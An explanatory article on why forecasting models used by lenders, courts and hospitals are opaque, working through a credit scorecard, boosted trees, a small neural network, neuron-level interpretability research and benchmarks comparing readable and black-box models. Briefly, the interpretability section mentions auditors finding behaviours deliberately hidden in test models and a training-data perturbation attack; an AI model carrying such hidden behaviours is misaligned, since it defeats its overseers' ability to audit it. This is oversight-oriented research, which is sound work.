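# Transparency problems of black-box models in forecasting and decision-making

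## What makes a forecasting or decision model a black box?

In forecasting and decision-making, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see, but the person cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Lenders, courts and hospitals use computer models to estimate whether a customer will repay, a defendant will reoffend or a patient will fall ill, and many of these models are black boxes to the people who depend on them. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) use the term in much the same sense for astronomers' software. They tie it to opacity, which means being unable to follow or understand how a result came about. Opacity is a problem for anyone who must check a result or wants to contest one.

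### Prediction, training and the cut-off

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. Each known fact, such as an applicant's income, is an input variable called a feature. The rule also contains fixed numbers, called parameters, that determine how much each feature counts. A person chooses these numbers in a hand-made rule, while in machine learning a program sets them by training on past cases with known outcomes.

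A lender's past cases are old loans, each recorded with the borrower's features and whether the borrower defaulted (stopped paying). The training program starts with a set of parameters, computes a probability of default p for every old loan, and compares it with what happened. A common measure of error adds up −ln(p) for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for each borrower who repaid. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a borrower who defaulted, an estimate of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while an estimate of 50% adds only 0.7. The program adjusts the parameters until the sum stops falling. The lender then freezes the parameters and applies the rule to new applicants.

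The model's output is a forecast of the applicant's risk of default. If the model is well calibrated, about 29 of every 100 applicants with an estimate of 29% will default. The forecast doesn't include a decision, so the lender sets a cut-off and refuses loans to applicants whose estimated risk is above it.

The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a lender earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default. If the risk of default is p, the lender earns an average of 1,000 × (1 − p) − 4,000 × p euros per loan, which is positive only when p is below 20%. A lender that earns less on each repaid loan would set a lower cut-off and refuse more people, even with the same forecasts. An applicant who disputes a refusal may therefore be disputing the risk estimate or the cut-off, and evidence against one doesn't show that the other is wrong.

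### A scorecard to check by hand

Take an invented lender whose model has three features: the applicant's debts as a percentage of yearly income (the debt ratio), the number of missed payments, and yearly income in thousands. Its scorecard reads:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.9 × missed payments − 0.02 × income

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians use the log-odds scale because a sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

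An applicant has a debt ratio of 45, one missed payment and an income of 30. The debt ratio contributes 0.04 × 45 = 1.8, the missed payment 0.9, and the income −0.6. Adding these to the model's constant of −3 gives −0.9. Raising e to the power −0.9 gives odds of 0.41, or 41 defaults for every 100 repayments. Dividing 0.41 by 1.41 converts these odds to a probability of 0.29. The lender refuses the application because the 29% risk of default is above the 20% cut-off.

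Anyone with a calculator can repeat every step and test changes. Without the missed payment, for example, the total falls to −1.8 and the risk to 14%, and the lender would have said yes.

The American scoring company FICO trains its credit models using formulas of this kind, which statisticians call logistic regression, and gives readability as a reason, according to Lipton (2016) in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In March 2026, the German credit agency SCHUFA introduced a published scorecard. According to SCHUFA, the scale runs from 100 to 999, and each of twelve criteria is worth a number of points that consumers can add up themselves. In the list in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, the points range from 264 for a record free of payment problems to 19 for an instalment loan paid off as agreed, and the twelve maximums add up to 999.

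Even so, the points do not fully explain a German loan decision. The company that requests the score makes the decision and also considers other factors, such as available income. Hampel and Heck's *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, written for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reported that the published score is not the only one. Companies can ask Schufa for further data on a person's creditworthiness, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Schufa rejects the charge that it is less open than it claims.

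### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: companies or states keep models secret, the people examining them lack technical skill, and the models' scale and workings make them hard to understand.

Even a simple formula is a black box to outsiders if it is kept secret. A lender's formula might fit on a single sheet of paper, but applicants cannot inspect it if the lender withholds the coefficients. On 28 January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the credit agency Schufa need not disclose its scoring formula. The law firm Hunton summarised the question as whether a credit agency must reveal how its formula weighs each factor. The legal scholar Jürgen Taeger said in an interview with the University of Oldenburg that the ruling was unsurprising because lower courts had already treated such formulas as trade secrets.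 COMPAS, software that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, seems to be another example. Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation suggests it is opaque to outsiders because it is proprietary, not because it is complex.

Disclosure helps only people who can use what they receive. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2025), surveyed people whose application for a loan or instalment purchase had been rejected. Forty percent said that nobody had given them a reason, and another 24% had received one but could not understand it. Some of that 24% may have lacked the skill to understand the reason, and others may have received a badly written letter, but the figures do not separate these cases.

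The third source of opacity remains even when everything is public and the reader is an expert. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network and publishes every weight. The network is built from layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on a transformed result. A patient statistician could compute any applicant's score. But the philosopher Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone who traces every unit's response may still have no idea why the network reached its result or how much each unit contributed. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

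A secret scorecard and a published network are thus both black boxes to the statistician, for unrelated reasons. For the lender's models the obstacles are these:

| Model | Applicant without statistics | Outside statistician | Lender's own modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | perhaps lack of skill | none | none |
| Secret scorecard | secrecy | secrecy | none |
| Published neural network | lack of skill, scale | scale | scale |

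Publication would cure the secret scorecard overnight. It has already happened to the network, and the statistician is not much better off.

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of a system, while others use the term for the situation of the person trying to understand it. The second usage fits the lender's case better, because the same secret scorecard is opaque to the applicant but not to the modeller. It also matches the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters. SCHUFA, for example, says that it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and that it has disclosed these methods to the data protection authority.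 Officials can then see what is kept secret from consumers, although an official examining several hundred trees may find that there are too many to follow.

Which information matters also depends on the purpose. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026, including those of people whose scores dropped, some sharply, when Schufa changed systems, although they could see no change in their own behaviour. Because the cases come from people who sought advice, they don't indicate how common such drops were. A consumer can fully explain the new score by adding up the published points, but would also need the old formula to explain the drop. Schufa's earlier scoring used more than 250 features, a consumer lawyer told Leitz in *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*.

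### What there is to follow

Lipton distinguishes three things that "following" a model can mean. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once, or at least work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The three-feature scorecard easily meets this standard. A scorecard with 250 features uses only multiplication and addition, but hardly anyone could hold it in mind. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable, and that a compact neural network may be easier to take in than an enormous linear model or a very deep decision tree.

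Decomposability, a less demanding standard, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can understand on its own, as when 0.9 is the weight of one missed payment. This rules out models with obscure features, such as anonymous or heavily processed variables. Lipton also warns that even a weight that looks easy to understand can mislead, because it depends on which other features the model contains. For instance, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

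The lender's scorecard can be misread in the same way, though less seriously. If the refused applicant's debts stay at 13,500, raising their income from 30,000 to 38,000 is enough to get under the cut-off, because a higher income also lowers the debt ratio. Someone who looked only at the income term would conclude that the applicant needed to earn about 55,000.

Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, even on new data, but in 2016 Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers. This may matter to a lender that retrains its model every month and wants to know that the result will not depend on the program's starting point.

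Researchers still sort models by these three notions, though the meaning of the last has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, as Lipton's argument would suggest. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an open mathematical process from input to output, which describes the finished model rather than its training. Two people who call a model algorithmically transparent may therefore mean different things.

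Creel objects to the idea that working through a calculation is enough to make a model transparent. A decision tree with thousands of branches may test only five conditions for a given applicant, and someone who checks those five has followed one path and knows little about the whole tree. Lipton had noticed that a tree's size can grow much faster than the length of its paths, so he suggested two kinds of simulatability. Creel makes a stricter distinction, arguing that the transparency of single predictions cannot substitute for the transparency of the model.

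Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. They concern only what puzzles competent people who have access to the model, so they leave out secrecy and lack of skill. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the logical rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of one run of the program, on particular hardware with particular data.

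Understanding a model's overall rule, its code, or a particular run does not guarantee understanding either of the other two. Cosmologists knew which function they wanted to compute with two standard software packages, but they discovered coding errors that the field had missed only when they compared the results. Balloon-borne telescopes can run correct code and still return corrupted data because cosmic rays flip bits in their memory. The overall rule of a large climate model can become unclear as programmers patch it over the years with fixes that work but have no basis in theory.

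Any of these could affect the refused applicant. Even if everyone agrees on the scorecard's formula, the software might treat a blank missed-payments field as zero, so that someone with one unrecorded missed payment gets a risk of 14% instead of 29%. Or the code might be correct, but a clerk might type an income of 3 instead of 30, which raises the risk to 41%. Reading the formula would not reveal either mistake.

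### Traceability and auditability

Suppose the applicant complains a year later. The lender finds the formula in its files, but the coefficients have changed twice since the refusal and there is no record of the debt ratio the software used on the day of the decision. Although the scorecard is still readable, nobody can reconstruct the refusal. The system lacks traceability, which is the ability to establish from records which data, model version, settings and people produced a result. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles, calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that those responsible can analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries.

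A lender can know exactly which model refused an applicant and still be unable to explain the refusal. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools that engineers already have for logging the datasets, code versions and settings of each training run. A lender that uses these tools and also stores each applicant's inputs can restore the exact network that refused someone and run it again. But those records don't explain why the network's weights turn that applicant's income and debt ratio into a refusal.

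Auditability is the ability of someone other than the operator to check claims about a system against evidence, so a lender that keeps perfect logs but shows them to nobody does not provide it. Guidance from The Alan Turing Institute, the British institute for data science and AI, first requires records of where the data came from, who was accountable at each step, and which suppliers took part. It then requires developers to let peers and overseers probe the system in operation.

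An auditor can check a model without being able to read it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, and argues that it makes formal oversight possible where those are lacking, although both make an audit more effective. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that outside auditors have exposed discriminatory results in working systems with little access to the operators' internal logs. An outsider could send the lender's network a thousand test applications and compare its answers with the lender's claims about it.

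Both requirements are more demanding when software does more than return a score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies auditability to AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of actions on their own. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after the work. This requires a log of the agent's inputs, the tools it called and the plans it rejected. Any tampering with the log must be detectable, because an operator who can secretly rewrite it can make almost any account of a decision appear correct.

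## Why can experts with full access still not read a trained model?

Suppose the lender hides nothing and gives an outside statistician the formula, the code, the training data and every log. The statistician could then explain any refusal by the three-feature scorecard, but could not do the same for many other models.

### When one feature changes the effect of another

In the scorecard, a missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default for every applicant. Now the lender switches to a model in which missed payments count only when the debt ratio is above 40:

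log-odds of default = −3 + 0.04 × debt ratio − 0.02 × income + 0.9 × missed payments (last term only if the debt ratio is above 40)

Under the new model, the applicant with a debt ratio of 45, one missed payment and an income of 30 still gets log-odds of −0.9, a risk of 29% and a refusal. Under the scorecard, paying off debts until the ratio reached 40 would have lowered the risk only to 25%, which is still above the 20% cut-off. Under the new model, it would lower the risk to 12%, because the missed payment would stop counting.

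Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A missed payment counts for 0.9 when the applicant's debt ratio is above 40 and for nothing otherwise. If half of all applicants are above 40, the average effect is 0.45, which is wrong for every applicant. It is also impossible to say how much of the refusal came from the debt and how much from the missed payment, because the 0.9 appears only when both are present. Feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the output, has to split that 0.9 by some convention.

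A model with 20 features and no interactions is a sum of 20 curves, and a person can look through 20 graphs in an afternoon. One interaction between two features is also manageable, because it fits in a table, with debt ratios down the side and missed payments across the top. But a third feature requires a separate table for each of its values. Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million groups of two or more in all, and any of these groups might have its own effect.

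*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a trade-off between how easily a model can be interpreted and how well it captures real relationships. Additive models are easy to interpret because each feature contributes separately, but most real relationships between many variables are not sums of one-feature curves. To capture them, a modeller has to add interaction terms, each of which makes the model harder to interpret. A lender can find out only from data how much accuracy it would lose by leaving these terms out.

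### Five hundred small trees

Gradient tree boosting, one of the two methods that SCHUFA says it uses, produces many interactions. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether income is below 31, and the result determines which test comes next. A tree with six levels of tests has up to 2⁶ = 64 end points, each holding a number. The training program builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. An applicant's score is the sum of one number from every tree.

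An ensemble of 500 such trees has up to 32,000 end points. To score one applicant, the model runs up to 3,000 tests and adds up 500 numbers. The statistician can read every test. On a typical path, the model might add 0.012 to the log-odds for a debt ratio above 38, an income below 31 and no missed payments.

The model is hard to read because its output is the sum of many trees. If the 0.012 comes from tree 212, it corrects the total of the first 211 trees, so it is a poor measure of how risky such applicants are. Tree 213 may cancel half of it. Income may also appear in hundreds of trees, with a different threshold in each. A raise of 1,000 euros could then move the applicant to a new end point in several trees at once, increasing the output of some and decreasing the output of others.

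The ensemble is hard to read because it is long and nobody can add its trees up into something short. If each of the 500 trees contained only one test, the statistician could add up all the trees that test income and draw the result as one curve. Doing the same for each feature would reduce the whole ensemble to 20 graphs without losing anything. Trees with two levels would reduce to curves and two-feature tables. With six levels, though, a term in the sum can involve six features, and 20 features form 38,760 groups of six.

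Seet and colleagues consider boosted trees easier to interpret than neural networks because every split tests a single feature. This simple structure lets a computer calculate some summaries exactly, but it helps a human reader less. A path through six tests combines up to six features, so trees also entangle features, as Seet and colleagues find neural networks do.

### Inside a small neural network

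A neural network puts intermediate values between the features and the score. The lender's statistician could write out a tiny one, with two units called A and B, as follows:

A = 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × income − 1

B = 0.02 × debt ratio − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.01 × income + 0.2

log-odds of default = −3.2 + 2 × A + 0.5 × B

If A or B is negative, the network replaces it with zero. For the same applicant, A is 1.15 and B is −0.1, which becomes zero. The log-odds are −3.2 + 2.3 = −0.9, as in the scorecard. Without the missed payment, A falls to 0.35 and B rises to 1.4, so the log-odds are −1.8, which also matches the scorecard.

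For this applicant, a missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds, but 0.9 doesn't appear anywhere in the network. The weight of missed payments is 0.8 in one unit and −1.5 in the other. The missed payment adds 1.6 through A and subtracts 0.7 through B, which stops falling when it reaches zero. For an applicant with the same income and a debt ratio of 20, A is zero with or without the missed payment, so only B changes, and the missed payment lowers the estimated risk from 6% to 4%. A lender would want to know that missing a payment improves some applicants' scores, but no single weight shows this.

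Different weights can also produce the same predictions. The statistician can multiply all four numbers in the formula for A by ten and change 2 × A to 0.2 × A. Every applicant still gets the same score, although the weight of missed payments in A has gone from 0.8 to 8. That weight therefore can't measure how much a missed payment affects an applicant's score.

A patient reader can still work out everything a network with two units does. Each unit is either at zero or above it, which makes four cases, and in each case the network reduces to an ordinary scorecard with its own coefficients. A network with 20 features and two layers of 100 units each has 12,301 weights and constants. Its 200 units allow 2²⁰⁰ such cases, a number with 61 digits, although real applicants can fall into only some of them. The units in the second layer receive the results of the first 100 units instead of debts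 or incomes. Each of those results may already mix all 20 features, so the second layer's weights have no meaning in terms that an applicant would recognise.

### The opacity of training

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that a network's training history is opaque, as well as the finished network. They distinguish prediction opacity, which means not knowing what patterns in the world a finished model has captured, from learning opacity, which means not understanding how its weights develop during training. A researcher can have the training program, its settings, the data and the code, which together describe the process completely, and still not understand how the weights develop.

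Most networks train by repeating one small step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Stein and Raidl compare this process to complex systems in nature, such as weather and animal populations, and find three properties that the two share.

One reason is that training is sensitive to its starting point. Training begins with random weights, and an engineer chooses how to draw them. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues in which a network trained successfully with one setting and failed to train at all with another that differed in a single parameter. In experiments by Glorot and Bengio in 2010, the way the weights were drawn changed the error on new data by up to 12%. Engineers can rarely predict such effects, so they often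 guess and then adjust.

Another reason is feedback between the weights during training. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so each training step changes the slopes for the next. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no workable formula for the path that a realistic network's weights take. Researchers run experiments instead, but they may design them to favour the result they hope for, leave key concepts vague, or get findings that others cannot reproduce.

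The last reason is that a trained model can be very sensitive to its training data. Koh and Liang made a change too small to see in one training image, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. This was a deliberate attack, so ordinary changes may have far less effect. The order of the data matters too. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network first on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and then on more varied ones. Its performance on new images depended on when they switched.

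Stein and Raidl conclude that these properties are essential to how networks learn, and that some of the opacity "may be irreducible". They add that it might be unrealistic to look for ways to reduce the opacity other than building readable models from the start.

Feedback alone can't make training opaque, because the lender's scorecard has it too. The slope for the missed-payments coefficient depends on each borrower's estimated risk, which depends on all the other coefficients. Yet training a scorecard leads to the same answer from any starting point, as Lipton noted of linear models. A network's training can reach many different solutions, and this seems to matter more than the feedback.

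People can also come to understand a property that never changes. The network built by He and colleagues remained just as sensitive to its starting weights, but they found a setting that worked, and other engineers could then use it. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest a way forward, which is to describe training in less detail. Ecologists, for example, can describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall without following each animal.

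Stein and Raidl's argument is also about how models learn, while the applicant's complaint is about the result. Someone can read a scorecard without knowing how the lender arrived at the coefficients. Stein and Raidl say only that a better understanding of training would most likely help people understand finished models. Their evidence does matter to a lender that retrains its network every month, because the lender can't know in advance whose results will change and so has to test each new version before using it.

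### Reading neurons

Experts can easily record the signals inside a network, but making sense of them is hard. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that researchers can look at billions of signals in a few minutes, while neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons. To interpret a signal, Bau asks what information it contains and what the network uses it for.

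The answers can differ. In 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind deleted neurons, which are units like A and B above, from image networks. Some neurons looked important because they responded to one recognisable kind of picture, such as cats. Deleting them barely affected performance, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018).

Many other neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, so Anthropic (2023), another AI company, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the mixed concepts into long lists.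 By 2024 and 2025 this approach had disappointed many of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams got different lists from the same model, and an entry that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata studied what makes individual neurons respond and how they connect. According to the paper, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which appear in pictures of both. Other neurons come to detect more by association, such as one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a modernized design but the same size and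 training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% of these responses had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak responses to include. For instance, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

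That choice of standard makes progress hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise, but a looser definition of success could explain part of it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

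A description that predicts what a neuron will do is better evidence than one that merely sounds right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how well descriptions predict neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They also report that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

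Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar view using a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it respond. When a neuron responds, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, to the values that later layers use. They translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

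One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron contributes the name "John". An automated description of what makes the neuron respond didn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

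That figure is only as reliable as the J-lens, which averages measurements from many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They have since built a version that filters out much of the noise.

### From a readable neuron to an explained decision

Even if every neuron in the lender's network had a clear and correct description, the statistician would be roughly where they were with the 500 trees, able to read each part but still having to work out their combined effect. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses each time the model ran, and its error measure rose by only 2.9%. But the remaining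 7.8% can still be a lot to read. If the same share applied to GPT-2 XL, about 24,000 responses would remain.

Neurons also interact, as features do. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. A neuron that looks harmless could do something different in combination with another. Similarly, the effect of a missed payment in the lender's second model depended on the debt ratio.

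Researchers can already explain some single outputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons caused particular outputs. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activity. This comes much closer to explaining a decision than a list of neuron meanings does. But these tasks have known answers and steps that a person can write down in advance. A credit risk estimate may combine dozens of weak influences, and nobody knows the right steps beforehand.

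The results may not hold for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on patterns across many neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in early networks to flaws in older designs, which might explain the difference. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the Goodfire methods work on models whose designs are secret. The experiments also used image and language models, so they don't show how readable the neurons of a credit model would be.

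Partial readings are still useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models. The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards practical work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

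## Does a readable model give worse predictions?

The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its three-feature scorecard. Its main reason to switch would be that another model predicts defaults better, so it needs to know how much less accurate a readable model would be. That depends on the data and on the black box it is considering. The strongest black boxes for tables of data are only a few years old.

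### The case against a trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model, though many researchers assume that more complex models are more accurate. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age, income or missed payments. On well-prepared data of this kind, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains on images.

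DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units. Academic publishing may also have strengthened the belief that readable models predict worse. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers a reason to put less effort into the older methods they compare their own with.

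Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by 1% at most. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then to explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model by Rudin's team won a prize.

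### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin also compared COMPAS, the proprietary score for reoffending risk, with this list of rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

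A program called CORELS produced the list from data on Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in less than a minute. Older programs add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. When such a program gives poor predictions, the cause may be a poor search rather than the requirement that the model be readable.

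The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors leaves more room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

A judge can also see at once that the list leaves out how serious the current crime is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, but many judges may not know it.

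The comparison is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and it seems hard to read mainly because it is secret. The example shows that three rules can match a long secret formula, but it doesn't compare them with boosted trees or a neural network. For that comparison, Rudin cites other research on reoffending, in which readable methods were about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods.

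The list also gives only a yes or a no, so a judge can't learn from it whether the risk is 30% or 70%. Being readable doesn't make the list fair either. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, though anyone who reads it can see this and object.

### From coefficients to curves

An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, is more flexible than a scorecard because a curve can bend. The lender's scorecard adds 0.04 for each extra point of debt ratio, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 6 or from 45 to 46. An additive model's curve for debt ratio could stay near zero up to a ratio of 30, rise steeply until 50 and then level off.

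Explainable Boosting Machines, or EBMs, build each feature's curve from boosted trees that test only that feature. By default, they also add terms for selected pairs of features. An EBM can therefore represent a missed payment that counts only when the debt ratio is high, but it can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once.

### A leaderboard of 99 entries

TabArena is a public benchmark with 51 datasets, 38 for predicting a category, such as default or repayment, and 13 for predicting a number. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026.

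The benchmark rates methods with Elo scores, as chess organisations rate players. If one method's rating is D points above another's, its chance of winning a comparison between the two is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model has a 50% chance of beating another with the same rating, and a 91% chance if its rating is 400 points higher. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest, an older method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 1,000.

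Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. A method that always lost by a tiny margin would get a very low rating, even though a user would hardly notice the difference. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. The last column below converts this into a rough error level, with the best method for each dataset at 100.

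| Method | Elo | Chance of beating LightGBM | Improvability | Rough error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (tabular foundation model) | 1,957 | 96% | 4.4% | 105 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | – | 17.1% | 121 |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 29% | 20.6% | 126 |
| Linear model | 988 | 8% | 33.8% | 151 |

The last three entries each combine several tuned versions of the method (versions whose settings the testers chose by trial). A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination, had a rating of 1,220.

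EBMs do worse than LightGBM in about 71% of comparisons, but their error is only about 4% higher. LightGBM is the kind of black box Rudin had in mind in 2018, and her argument holds up fairly well against it, at least for additive models. Linear models have about 25% more error than LightGBM, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that logistic regression often does as well. Even EBMs have about 20% more error than Kumo-Tabular.

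Readable models also compare better with black-box models at predicting categories than at predicting numbers. The ratings give EBMs a 34% chance of beating LightGBM at the first task, but only 11% at the second. A lender is therefore less likely to sacrifice accuracy by choosing a readable model if it wants to predict who will default than if it wants to predict how much money it will lose.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and reports another difference between the two tasks. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently ahead, and dataset characteristics such as size were little help in choosing one. A lender predicting defaults may therefore have to try several methods. Methods that search for especially small models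 took much longer to train.

The gaps depend on which datasets a benchmark includes. Cheng and colleagues also give ratings for BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets in which some tests use later periods or new groups of cases. On BeyondArena, a linear model has a 20% chance of beating LightGBM, compared with 8% on TabArena. LightGBM has a 17% chance of beating Kumo-Tabular, compared with 4% on TabArena.

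TabArena's leaders change quickly. By 16 November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries, according to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026). A new version of LimiX-2 was first with about 1,998 points, followed by Kumo-Tabular with about 1,971. Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, was fourth with 1,904, though its margin of error overlapped with those of the three models above it.

Leaderboards can't test Rudin's argument that reading a model helps people notice and correct faulty data, because every method gets the same fixed table. The New York team made most of its progress through such corrections. A lender with messy records might gain more from them than from switching to the top-rated model.

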